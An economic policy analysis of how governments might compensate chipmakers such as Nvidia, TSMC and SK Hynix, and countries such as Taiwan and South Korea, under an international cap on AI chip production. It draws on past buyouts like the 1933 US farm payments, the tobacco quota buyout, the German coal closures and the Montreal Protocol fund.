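Governments sometimes pay owners to win their cooperation, even when no court would require payment. In 1933 the United States began paying farmers who agreed to plant less cotton, wheat and other crops. The payments were based on the land farmers left idle or their past output, and came to roughly $1 billion by the end of 1935. A tax on mills and other processors funded the payments until the Supreme Court struck down the scheme in 1936, after which Congress used general revenue.

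The first cotton programme shows that output can stay up even when farmers comply. Farmers ploughed up about 10 million acres, roughly a quarter of the crop, but the 1933 harvest was still about 13 million bales, the same as in 1932. Yields were high, and farmers had given up their worst land. The harvest fell to under 10 million bales in 1934, after Congress added compulsory quotas and a drought struck. A chipmaker paid to close production lines would likewise choose its oldest ones.

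Landowners received most of the money. Many then needed fewer tenants and sharecroppers, and those they no longer needed lost their homes as well as their work. A buyout that paid only the firms holding quotas could similarly leave out TSMC's suppliers and Taiwan's server workers.

### Buying back tobacco quotas

The 2004 tobacco buyout was unusual because it paid farmers for the end of a production limit. Since the 1930s, federal quotas had restricted how much tobacco each farm could sell, which kept prices high and made the right to sell valuable. Many owners rented their quotas to other farmers.

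When Congress abolished tobacco quotas, it paid owners $7 per pound of quota and active growers $3, in ten yearly instalments. Cigarette makers and importers funded the payments, which came to about $9.6 billion. Tobacco output fell by about a quarter in the first year, as many small farmers left the business. Output later partly recovered.

Free chip permits could create the same problem. If Nvidia or TSMC earned scarcity rent from its permits for years, it would have a reason to oppose lifting the cap, and governments might have to buy the permits back.

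### Closing coal plants and scrapping fishing boats

Germany compensated the owners of coal plants it closed in two ways. For lignite, a soft brown coal, it negotiated payments of €2.6 billion to RWE and up to €1.75 billion to LEAG, mainly for lost profits and the cost of restoring the mines sooner. For most hard-coal plants, it held auctions and paid the owners who asked for the least compensation. The federal budget financed both.

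The first auction, in 2020, closed 4.8 gigawatts for €317 million. Winners received about €66,000 per megawatt on average, although the maximum bid was €165,000. Owners had good reason to bid early, because the maximum fell in later rounds and those who waited too long risked closure without payment. One winner was Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which had opened only in 2015.

Germany's coal-fired electricity output has roughly halved since 2018, but carbon prices and the growth of wind and solar power explain much of the fall. The government also promised coal regions up to €40 billion by 2038, about nine times what it agreed to pay the lignite companies.

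Fishing buybacks have a weaker record. In 2003 the United States paid $46 million to retire 91 trawlers and their permits on the West Coast, at prices set by the owners' bids. Taxpayers contributed $10 million, and the owners of the remaining boats borrowed the other $36 million from the government and repaid it through a fee on their catch. The buyback cut the number of boats by about a third, but separate limits determined how many fish the remaining boats could catch.

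After a fishing-boat buyout, the remaining owners can buy bigger engines and better nets if limits on fishing are weak. In 2011 the European Court of Auditors concluded that EU measures, including payments for scrapping boats, had failed to bring fleets into line with fish stocks. Paying one chipmaker to close would similarly achieve little if its rivals could expand.

### The Montreal Protocol's fund

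The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Developing countries were reluctant to join without help, so in 1990 richer members agreed to create a fund for them. Donors have given the fund roughly $5 billion, with each donor's share based on its contribution to the United Nations.

The fund pays the extra cost of complying, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. It also agreed to pay China $150 million over ten years for closing its CFC production, provided inspectors confirmed each year's cuts. Worldwide, the protocol has eliminated about 99% of the controlled ozone-depleting chemicals.

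Payment did not prevent all cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery.

The fund cost little partly because CFC manufacturers could sell substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, received nothing from the fund but earned money from substitutes. Memory makers also have other products to sell, but Nvidia has nothing that could replace most of its AI chip sales.

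### Why Ecuador's Yasuní plan failed

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, offered to leave about 850 million barrels of oil under the Yasuní rainforest if the rest of the world paid $3.6 billion, about half the expected revenue. The United Nations agreed to run a trust fund for the money. By August 2013 the fund had received about $13 million, less than 0.4% of the target, and Correa cancelled the plan. Drilling began in 2016.

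Every country would have benefited from the forest and the lower emissions whether it paid or not, so each had a reason to let others pay. Correa blamed the donors, but they also had reasons to distrust the offer. He kept a backup plan to drill, and a later president could have drilled after taking the money. Ecuador promised refunds if that happened, but donors couldn't be sure of getting them. Germany, an early supporter, withdrew its support in 2010, partly because its development minister did not want to set a precedent for paying countries to leave oil in the ground.

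The Montreal fund largely avoided these problems because its donors had agreed on their shares and paid in stages for cuts that inspectors could check. In a 2023 referendum, about 59% of Ecuadorian voters chose to stop the Yasuní drilling, with no payment from abroad.

### How large were these sums?

The table compares the buyouts with five chip firms' latest quarterly profits, multiplied by four. Euros are converted at an assumed $1.15, and only the farm payments are adjusted for inflation.

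| Payment or profit | Billions of dollars | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US farm payments | about 25 | 1933–1935 |
| US tobacco quotas | 9.6 | 2005–2014 |
| German lignite | up to 5.0 | total agreed |
| Montreal Protocol fund | about 5 | since 1991 |
| German nuclear settlement | 2.8 | 2021 |
| German hard coal, first auction | 0.4 | 2020 |
| West Coast trawlers | 0.05 | 2003 |
| Yasuní, requested | 3.6 | 13 years |
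| Yasuní, received | 0.01 | by 2013 |
| Samsung's chip division, operating profit | 321 | one year |
| Nvidia, net income | 261 | one year |
| SK Hynix, operating profit | 251 | one year |
| TSMC, net income | 96 | one year |
| ASML, net income | 23 | one year |

The buyouts total about $48 billion, or 5% of what the five firms earn in a year. Nvidia takes about two weeks to earn as much as the whole tobacco buyout paid.

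The farm payments came to about 0.5% of American GDP a year, which would be $160 billion in a $32 trillion economy. A rich country has therefore run a programme of this size before, though it paid millions of farmers during a depression rather than a few very profitable companies.

A cap would take less from the firms than their total profits, since a freeze could leave profits at their present level. Past buyouts may also be a poor guide to the price per unit of lost production, because many of the owners had weak prospects. A new coal plant costs well over €1 million per megawatt, but German owners accepted about €66,000 per megawatt to close theirs because they expected carbon prices to make the plants less profitable anyway. Chipmakers would probably accept such low offers only in a slump.

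## What compensation could make a cap acceptable?

Nobody appears to have published a plan for compensating chip firms under a production cap. Some campaigners who want to dismantle the industry have suggested buyouts, but they haven't specified prices or a source of money. The more detailed proposals offer benefits to states rather than firms. Scher and colleagues would encourage countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would turn to economic sanctions if those incentives failed. They concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would give middle powers a share of the world's computing capacity in return for joining.

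Washington has already paid chipmakers to accept limits on where they expand. Fortune (2025) reported that the Biden administration barred firms such as TSMC and Intel from expanding advanced production in China if they took American subsidies. Because the firms could still build without limit elsewhere, this is not a precedent for paying them to accept a cap on total production. The payment schemes below are instead options drawn from economics, and their costs are illustrative.

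### How large would the bill be?

Governments could pay for money that firms have already sunk, for their present profit or for the growth they expected. For Nvidia, a three-year halt would cost very different amounts by each standard:

- **Sunk money:** up to $187 billion, for parts it has promised to buy and could no longer use.
- **Present profit:** about $730 billion. Nvidia earns $261 billion a year, and data centres bring in 93% of its revenue.
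- **Expected growth:** about $1.2 trillion, if data-centre sales would otherwise have risen to $690 billion a year and stayed there.

If the halt were permanent, the third standard would approach Nvidia's whole market value, which was about $5.1 trillion on 14 September 2026.

The next table estimates how much yearly after-tax profit the main firms would lose compared with today if AI chip prices stayed the same. The figures for the memory makers include the fall in ordinary memory prices at an elasticity of 1. Broadcom's figure is based on an assumed 40% profit margin on its AI chip revenue, which was $16.7 billion in its latest reported quarter (박, 2026, *AI 속도조절론 반박한 브로드컴 CEO "칩 수요 안 꺾여"*).

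| Billions of dollars a year | Freeze | Half | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 0 | 121 | 243 |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | 0 | 61 | 122 |
| TSMC | 0 | 16 | 32 |
| Broadcom | 0 | 13 | 27 |
| ASML | 7 | 10 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 221 | 436 |

AMD, Micron and the server makers would add to these totals.

The table below shows the three-year bill under all three standards. Sunk money is Nvidia's surplus parts plus 30% of TSMC's capital spending in 2025 ($41 billion, according to Stratechery) and 2026 (about $62 billion). For expected growth, the table assumes that without a cap, profit from AI chips would be 60% higher than today, in line with Nvidia's forecast for fiscal 2028. ASML's loss stays the same.

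| Three-year bill, billions of dollars | Freeze | Half | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already sunk | up to 19 | up to 80 | up to 220 |
| Present profit | 20 | 660 | 1,310 |
| Expected growth | 780 | 1,430 | 2,070 |

Compensating firms for a freeze could cost about $20 billion or nearly $800 billion, depending on the standard used to measure their losses. Governments would probably argue that firms whose profits stay at a record level have lost nothing, while the firms would point to the higher profits they had forecast.

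Money already invested is a small part of what a halt would cost because the industry earns so much compared with what it invests. Dwarkesh's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* notes that one year of Nvidia's revenue almost matched 25 years of research and capital spending at the five largest chip-equipment companies.

Paying companies for expected growth would also give them a reason to raise their forecasts before negotiations began. Broadcom expects AI chip revenue of $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028, and its chief executive, Hock Tan, kept those forecasts after September's calls for a slowdown. At a 40% margin, the 2028 figure would entitle Broadcom to $92 billion a year under a halt, instead of $27 billion.

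A longer cap would cost far more. One commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimates that heavy restrictions on the supply of computing power could gain 15 to 30 years. Replacing profits at their present level during a 15-year halt would cost about $6.5 trillion.

### When free permits cover the loss

Free permits would cost governments nothing, but chip buyers and AI users would pay for them through higher prices. Permit holders would keep the scarcity rent.

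The table shows what would happen to Nvidia's data-centre business if governments halved AI chip output and gave the company free permits. The elasticity of demand is 1. In the last column, a ban on large training runs also removes a third of demand.

| Billions of dollars a year | Today | Half, free permits | Half, free permits and training ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 430 | 430 | 287 |
| Production costs | 108 | 54 | 54 |
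| Gross profit (rounded) | 323 | 376 | 233 |
| Change in gross profit | | +54 | −90 |

The free permits more than cover Nvidia's loss unless governments also ban large training runs, in which case Nvidia is $90 billion a year worse off. The ban causes that whole loss. A ban alone would reduce Nvidia's gross profit to $215 billion, and adding the cap and its free permits would raise it by $18 billion. Governments would have to decide whether to compensate Nvidia for only the cap or for the ban as well.

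Even in the favourable case, Nvidia's suppliers SK Hynix, Samsung, TSMC and ASML would together lose about $108 billion a year before tax, and none of them would hold a permit. If chip prices doubled, the permits for Nvidia's chips would be worth $215 billion a year, and Nvidia would need only three-quarters of them to keep its present gross profit. Governments could give the rest to the suppliers, who would recover $54 billion a year, half of their loss, by selling them to Nvidia. Permits for Broadcom's and AMD's chips could cover some of the remainder.

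### Auctioning the permits

If governments auctioned all the permits, they could share the proceeds among the countries that lost most. Halving output would cost South Korea about $77 billion a year, Taiwan about $26 billion and the Netherlands about $15 billion, based on the middle of the earlier estimates. An auction that raised the full $215 billion could cover all three losses and leave $97 billion. Nvidia would lose half its gross profit unless it received some of the remainder.

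This arrangement would not work under a training ban either. Chip prices would rise by a third instead of doubling, so the permits would be worth only about $72 billion a year, which is less than South Korea's loss alone.

The treaty would have to fix each country's share before the first auction, because whichever government collected the money would be tempted to keep it. In 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China (Fortune, *‘We negotiated a little deal’*, 2025). The deal gave no share to Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of those chips. It may also have been unconstitutional, so an auction would need a firmer legal basis.

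### Paying to close lines

Governments could hold a reverse auction, as Germany did for coal plants, and pay the firms that asked for the least to close production lines. Taxpayers would fund the payments, and the firms that stayed open would also gain if prices rose.

Asking firms to name their price for closing production lines could work for the lines that stack high-bandwidth memory. Suppose SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron each have ten lines, and governments want to close 15 of the 30. If one firm asks too much, the other two have 20 lines between them, so governments can buy all 15 closures from them. To halt production entirely, governments would need all 30 lines, so each firm could ask for almost any price.

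TSMC would be in that position under any serious cap. It has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors used in AI chips, according to notes on MIRI's draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It. An auction with one bidder is effectively a negotiation, and governments could increase their bargaining power, as Germany did, by announcing that lines still open after a certain date will close without payment.

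Closures would be fairly easy to check if whole factories shut, and Barnett and colleagues suggest using satellite images and electricity monitoring. But TSMC makes AI chips and phone processors with much of the same equipment, so inspectors would have to visit the production lines or count the chips.

### Guaranteeing sales of other chips

Governments could help TSMC and the memory makers sell other products. For memory, the simplest way is to guarantee makers a minimum price. If halving AI chip output lowered the price of an ordinary memory chip from $51 to $41, a government payment of about $8 a chip would fully compensate SK Hynix and Samsung for their lost sales of both ordinary memory and the memory used in AI chips. This would cost taxpayers $77 billion a year, and PC and phone makers would still pay $41 a chip.

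The guarantee would need a limit on volume, since both companies would otherwise produce more memory to earn more subsidy. It would also be hard to defend to voters while SK Hynix makes record profits. A lower guarantee that paid out only if prices fell below the cost of production might never cost anything.

TSMC would benefit more from orders than from a minimum price. Governments could order processors for hospitals, schools or the armed forces, but half of its AI business is worth $28 billion a year, and few public bodies need that many chips. Any surplus chips they stored would soon be obsolete.

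### A levy on chips already running

Owners of installed AI chips, such as Amazon and Google, could gain from a cap, and a levy on their chips could compensate the companies that make new ones.

If a cap added $1 an hour to what the average chip earns and the levy took half of that, the levy would raise about $88 billion a year from the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. That is four-fifths of what Nvidia's suppliers would lose if output were halved. Owners would keep a chip running as long as it earned more than the levy plus its electricity cost, so the supply of computing power and its rental price would hardly change. Owners would therefore find it hard to pass the levy on.

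Some owners would pay the levy without having gained, such as a neocloud that had already rented out its chips for years at a fixed price. Governments could exempt those contracts until they end, but the levy would then raise less money at first.

Other taxes would be less well targeted. Bornstein and Bedi discuss taxing data centres' electricity or the number of calculations companies perform. They object that an electricity tax would penalise data centres with clean power and encourage companies to move. Under a cap with monitored data centres, inspectors would already be counting the chips.

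### Building in order to be paid, and holding out for more

A firm that expected $1.5 billion for closing a production line that costs $1 billion to build would build more lines. The best way to prevent this is to base payments on output in a year that has already ended. Grandfathering does this if governments choose an early enough year. They could use the year to August 2026, which ended before the calls for a slowdown, so no firm could increase its claim by expanding now.

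An old baseline would be unfair to AMD or a start-up that had grown since. Benchmarking, the other common method that Bornstein and Bedi describe, bases allowances on current output and an efficiency standard. It would treat newer firms better, but would encourage all firms to expand again.

Buyers would have a similar incentive. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile computing power. A short notice period would limit stockpiling but leave TSMC less time to recover the cost of its machines, which would strengthen the case for compensating it.

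Countries could also demand more money because the cap depends on their cooperation. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as controlling key chokepoints in the chip industry. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman expects such countries to bargain over sovereignty, exemptions and industrial profits, among other things.

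Taiwan and South Korea may have less bargaining power than they appear to, because an AI chip needs both a processor from TSMC and memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. If Taiwan limited processors, South Korea could not increase the number of AI chips by making more memory. A cap could therefore work for a while even if it controlled only one stage of production. However, rivals at that stage could undermine it. If Taiwan limited TSMC and South Korea refused to join, Samsung's foundry could try to win TSMC's customers.

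The United States took a similar risk when it restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China in October 2022, because Japanese and Dutch companies could have replaced the American suppliers over time. Both governments agreed to join the restrictions in January 2023, although some officials preferred to call the result an "understanding", according to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*.

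Governments could discourage countries from holding out for more money by publishing a single compensation formula for all countries and paying less to those that join late. A country that could block the cap might still get a better offer in private, and the others would then ask for the same.

### Would the payments last, and would firms accept the cap?

Chip-producing countries have reason to distrust promises that depend on the next election. The Biden administration had a handshake agreement with the Dutch government to limit maintenance of chipmaking machines in China, but the Dutch backed away after Donald Trump won in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). A new US administration could end payments to Taiwan just as quickly.

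A larger agreement might not last either. Friedman notes that Plan A estimates a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. A complete collapse would at least free TSMC to make chips again. Taiwan would be worse off if the payments stopped and the other members still insisted on the cap.

Paying in advance is the safest option. Donors could put three years of payments into a trust fund before the cap begins and release the money each quarter after inspections. Bornstein and Bedi suggest a similar scheme for AI developers, who would pay a deposit and get it back with interest if their models caused no safety problems. Free permits have the advantage that no parliament has to approve a budget for them each year.

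Taiwan could also insist on keeping its idle production lines in working order so that it could restart them if the compensation stopped. But this would make it easier for Taiwan to break the agreement, so other members might prefer to pay extra to have the lines dismantled.

A treaty should also say who decides when members disagree. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that governments would hesitate to sign without a procedure for settling disputes. A compensation scheme would produce many disputes, for example over how much of SK Hynix's loss came from the cap and how much from an ordinary memory slump. An arbitration panel with a deadline could handle these better than direct talks between two presidents.

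Some companies would lobby against the cap even if the payments were completely reliable. Barnett expects AI companies to resist restraint as they resist regulation now, and says that large investments will depend on continued progress. Nvidia might join them even if it kept its present profit, because it expects to earn much more without a cap. Compensation would remove that motive entirely only if it also covered the profit growth Nvidia expects.

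It would be cheaper to give other groups a reason to defend the cap. If auction revenue paid for pensions in Taiwan or tax cuts in South Korea, ending the cap would take money from voters. Yearly payments would protect the cap better than a lump sum, because a firm that has already been paid in full would lose no payments by lobbying to end it. But overly generous payments could make the cap hard to lift, as happened with tobacco quotas.

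### What money cannot replace

Taiwan would want protection as well as money. A payment of $26 billion a year could replace the income it would lose if AI chip output were halved, but it would not give the United States a reason to defend the island. Americans who study chip policy often consider chip supply and Taiwan's security together. A 2023 Hoover Institution study, for example, covers how the United States could secure its chip supply while preserving Taiwan's self-government and stability in the Taiwan Strait.

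A formal American security guarantee would be the obvious compensation for Taiwan, but China would almost certainly refuse to sign a treaty containing one. The United States could make the promise outside the treaty, or sell Taiwan more weapons. Treaty members could also let Taiwan keep its current share of permitted production, so that the cap did not speed up TSMC's move to Arizona.

A cap would also make Taiwan's own AI plans harder to achieve. The "AI island" programme aims for NT$15 trillion (about $492 billion) of AI-driven output by 2040 and a place among the world's top five countries by computing power, Tom's Hardware reported. Cash would be poor compensation if computing power became too scarce to buy. A reserved share of new chips would address this more directly.

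The United States already uses access to chips as a diplomatic tool. Under the reported terms of a deal with Washington, the United Arab Emirates could import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42, according to Just Security. At the B200's present price, 500,000 chips would cost $16 billion. If a cap doubled the price, the right to buy them at the old price would be worth $16 billion a year. Other buyers would bear that cost, because each chip reserved for the Emirates would leave one fewer for them. If production halted altogether, governments could offer only time on existing chips.

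Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that countries would join mainly for access to chips. Members would not export large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that had not passed international safeguards. This would put strong pressure on countries that only buy chips and less on Taiwan, though even Taiwan needs Korean memory and Dutch chipmaking machines.

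Countries can also break agreements that promise access to chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that it is difficult to make shared export controls hold up if a member later decides to leave. A country could join, collect several years' worth of chips and then withdraw. Members could reduce that risk by instead offering computing time in data centres abroad, which they could cut off if the country left.

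### How governments have responded

Governments have so far shown little interest in a slowdown, with or without compensation. President Trump rejected the September 2026 calls for one because he wanted the United States to stay ahead of China, and called them a conspiracy that benefits China. Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy. Hsiao reported in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (2026) that European governments said halting AI was not an option. According to Hsiao, President Xi Jinping was promoting a China-led open-source AI network for developing economies that same weekend, and Amodei conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries might not be achievable.

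The US government has been more willing to limit who buys chips, but its plans change often. In March 2026 the Commerce Department was reportedly considering export licences that depended on how much computing power a company wanted. It withdrew the proposal before formally issuing it, according to Fudan University.

In June 2026, Taiwan was considering curbs on AI chip sales to China to match American policy, but its leaders were uncomfortable about restricting the industry that has made Taiwan's stock market the world's fifth largest, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). They would presumably object much more strongly to a cap on production for all customers.

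None of these governments was responding to an offer of compensation. Money might change minds in Taipei, where the worry is largely economic, but it would do little in Washington or Beijing, where each government fears that the other would gain from a slowdown. Friedman argues that an agreement generous enough to attract China would be unacceptable to the United States, while one that preserved the American lead would look to China like containment. A freeze has the second problem, because it would let American companies keep most of the world's AI chips. Offering China more chips in return would turn Congress against the freeze before anyone discussed payments to Nvidia.

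### Should shareholders be paid when they knew the risk?

Many taxpayers would question why they should compensate the owners of some of the most profitable companies in history. Investors have known since at least 2022 that governments might restrict AI chips, so they have probably paid somewhat less for the shares. Full compensation would remove that risk but let investors keep the discount they received for accepting it.

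Promising compensation could also increase the eventual bill, because investors who expected a government to cover their losses would put more money into chip factories. And if governments capped AI chips because they considered advanced AI dangerous, many voters would find it perverse to pay the companies that supplied it.

This is a strong argument against paying compensation for expected growth, and against paying Nvidia much at all. Nvidia has already earned far more than it invested, and it has no veto over a treaty. The argument is weaker for TSMC, which built factories in Arizona with American subsidies and encouragement. It hardly applies to server workers in Taiwan or small suppliers that expanded at a customer's request, since they had no share price in which to see the risk and few ways to spread it.

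The objection also applies only if compensation is meant to be fair. Governments might pay because they need Taiwan's and South Korea's cooperation, whether or not TSMC's shareholders deserve the money. In that case they should pay the states rather than the firms. If South Korea received $77 billion a year, its parliament could decide how to divide it among SK Hynix, Samsung, and the workers, pensioners and taxpayers who depend on them.
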